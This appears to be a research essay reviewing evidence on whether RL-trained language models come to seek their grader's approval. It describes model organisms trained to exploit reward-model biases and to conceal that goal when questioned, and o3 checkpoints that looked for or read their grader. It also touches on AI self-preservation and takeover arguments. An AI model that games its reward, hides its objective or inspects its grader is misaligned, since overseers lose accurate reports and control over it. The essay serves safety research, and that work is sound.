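The evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. These tasks do not show whether a model would make long-term plans to win approval or take control of its grader. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret because the model might have failed to recall the documents. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might recognize fake documents.

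### A policy built to please reward models

Anthropic has deliberately built a policy organised around its scorer. It trained one of its Haiku models to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this, then challenged teams of researchers to discover the hidden goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

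1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and counted the biases that each answer exploited. They then used DPO to make the answers with high counts more probable than those with low counts. Five biases were left out of this stage.
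3. They trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

The second stage made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often too. It had never earned a reward for them, so it must have combined what it had read about reward models with a learned tendency to do what they reward. Training on the high-scoring answers without the comparisons made it exploit the omitted biases less.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as by quoting a country's population, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama, the feature responded to chemistry and technology as well as machine learning. They did not test whether altering the feature changed the model's behaviour, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing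 it.

In another test, the model read a news article that described a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the original Haiku model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model showed only a small difference, which could have been chance. It may have learned to exploit the biases in its documents without learning to please reward models in general.

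These models show that a policy can pursue a scorer's approval, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so. Sheshadri and colleagues supplied the description of the scorer and generated many of the training answers with a prompt that told the model to maximise its reward. The scores came from a language model that counted biases, so the policy learned about reward models from text, not from a reward model that shared its backbone.

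### Whether reward is too abstract to be a goal

Some years before these measurements, Ngo argued in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that reward would be hard to learn as a goal because it is abstract and only distantly related to what a policy observes. The CoinRun agent, for example, sees coins and walls but never its reward. Ngo compared policies with people, who care far more about pain and pleasure than about how their brains' reward centres are connected. Ngo also thought that reward is not a natural concept outside training, so it is unclear what a policy pursuing it would do there.

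Paul Christiano replied that reward has a clear meaning in a typical episode after release, namely the reward the policy would get if developers selected that episode for training. Turner described a case where this reward is hard to determine, in which an AI copies itself to another server and the original laboratory then blows up. Ajeya Cotra, whose account of AI takeover Ngo was criticising, thought it about 50% likely that an AI system would come to care about some version of reward.

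The o3 results count against the claim that reward, or at least the grader's approval, is hard to learn as a guide to action. Late in the run, the model's beliefs about its grader largely determined whether it kept a promise. A language model can also learn about graders in ways that the CoinRun agent could not, because its pretraining text describes them and, in programming tasks, the grader may be a file it can open. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples.

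But Ngo later narrowed the objection to policies that value reward for its own sake in a way that leads them to seek power over the long term. Ngo expected policies with other goals to seek reward as a means to those goals. The grader gap does not distinguish between these cases, so it does not refute the narrower objection.

Some evidence also supports the view that reward matters less outside training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which internal representations of being graded were less active in deployment than in training. Suppressing these representations lowered the model's reward and reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, but did not cause any egregious increase in misconduct. Anthropic could not find the concept of being graded with sparse autoencoders, possibly because it is complex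 and made up of several other concepts.

These results do not contradict those from o3, because suppressing a model's awareness of being graded is different from changing its belief about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model might rely on its beliefs about the grader in a programming task that resembles its training, and on other habits in conversation.

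### What a common backbone might change

A shared backbone could make the grader an easier goal to adopt. A policy that starts as a copy of its reward model already has nearly all the features from which the reward model computes its scores, so it needs to learn little to predict those scores. A commenter on Ngo's posts similarly argued that if a network already represents the reward function, the goal of getting reward is simple because it requires only a pointer to that representation. The commenter added that any fixed representation would probably be imperfect, and that a policy could improve on it by reasoning about the reward while it works. A shared backbone should therefore matter less for policies that reason at length.

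However, the intended concept is just as available to the policy. If the hidden states represent accuracy, the policy can act on accuracy without also representing a grader that rewards it. Shared knowledge may also remove one of the incentives to study the grader. In the example of the 100 questions, pursuing high scores earned more reward than pursuing accuracy only because the reward model made five mistakes that the policy could recognise. A reward model with all of the policy's knowledge would make fewer such mistakes. The two networks might still share some errors, but these would not reduce the reward of a policy that pursued accuracy, because it would make the same errors.

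This argument applies to gaps in the reward model's knowledge but not to preferences it learns from human comparisons, such as a preference for confident answers. A policy might learn that confidence is irrelevant to accuracy and still get more reward by sounding confident.

Similarity between the networks could also make the problem harder to measure. If the policy's judgement of an answer always matched the reward model's score, it could get high rewards without having any concept of a grader. Changing its beliefs about graders would then not change its behaviour, so its grader gap would be near zero, yet it would still repeat the reward model's errors. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a policy has learned the intended goal.

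Ngo, while admitting to being confused about how to reason about this, raised the possibility that a policy and its critic might act as a single agent if they are two output layers on one network. If they are separate copies of one model, whether they share a goal would depend on whether their goals refer to themselves. Two copies that wanted to cure a disease would have the same goal, but two copies that each wanted to preserve their own weights would not. Similar reasoning might apply to a judge that shares the policy's weights and has its own goals, but this is still speculation.

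No published experiment appears to vary the grader's backbone and measure reward-seeking. Redwood's models show that reward-seeking doesn't require a shared backbone, because they were graded by unit tests, which have no backbone. Kim and Choi compared judges built on the student's own model with judges built on other models, but they measured whether the student picked up the judge's incidental traits, not whether it sought the judge's approval.

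Researchers could supply the missing evidence by measuring the grader gap before and after training in the comparison proposed earlier, between a reward model related to the policy and an unrelated one. The two reward models would need to make similar numbers of mistakes that the policy can recognise, because such mistakes can encourage reward-seeking whatever the backbone. They should also test both policies on questions that their reward models get wrong, to identify a policy that shares its reward model's errors without aiming for high reward.
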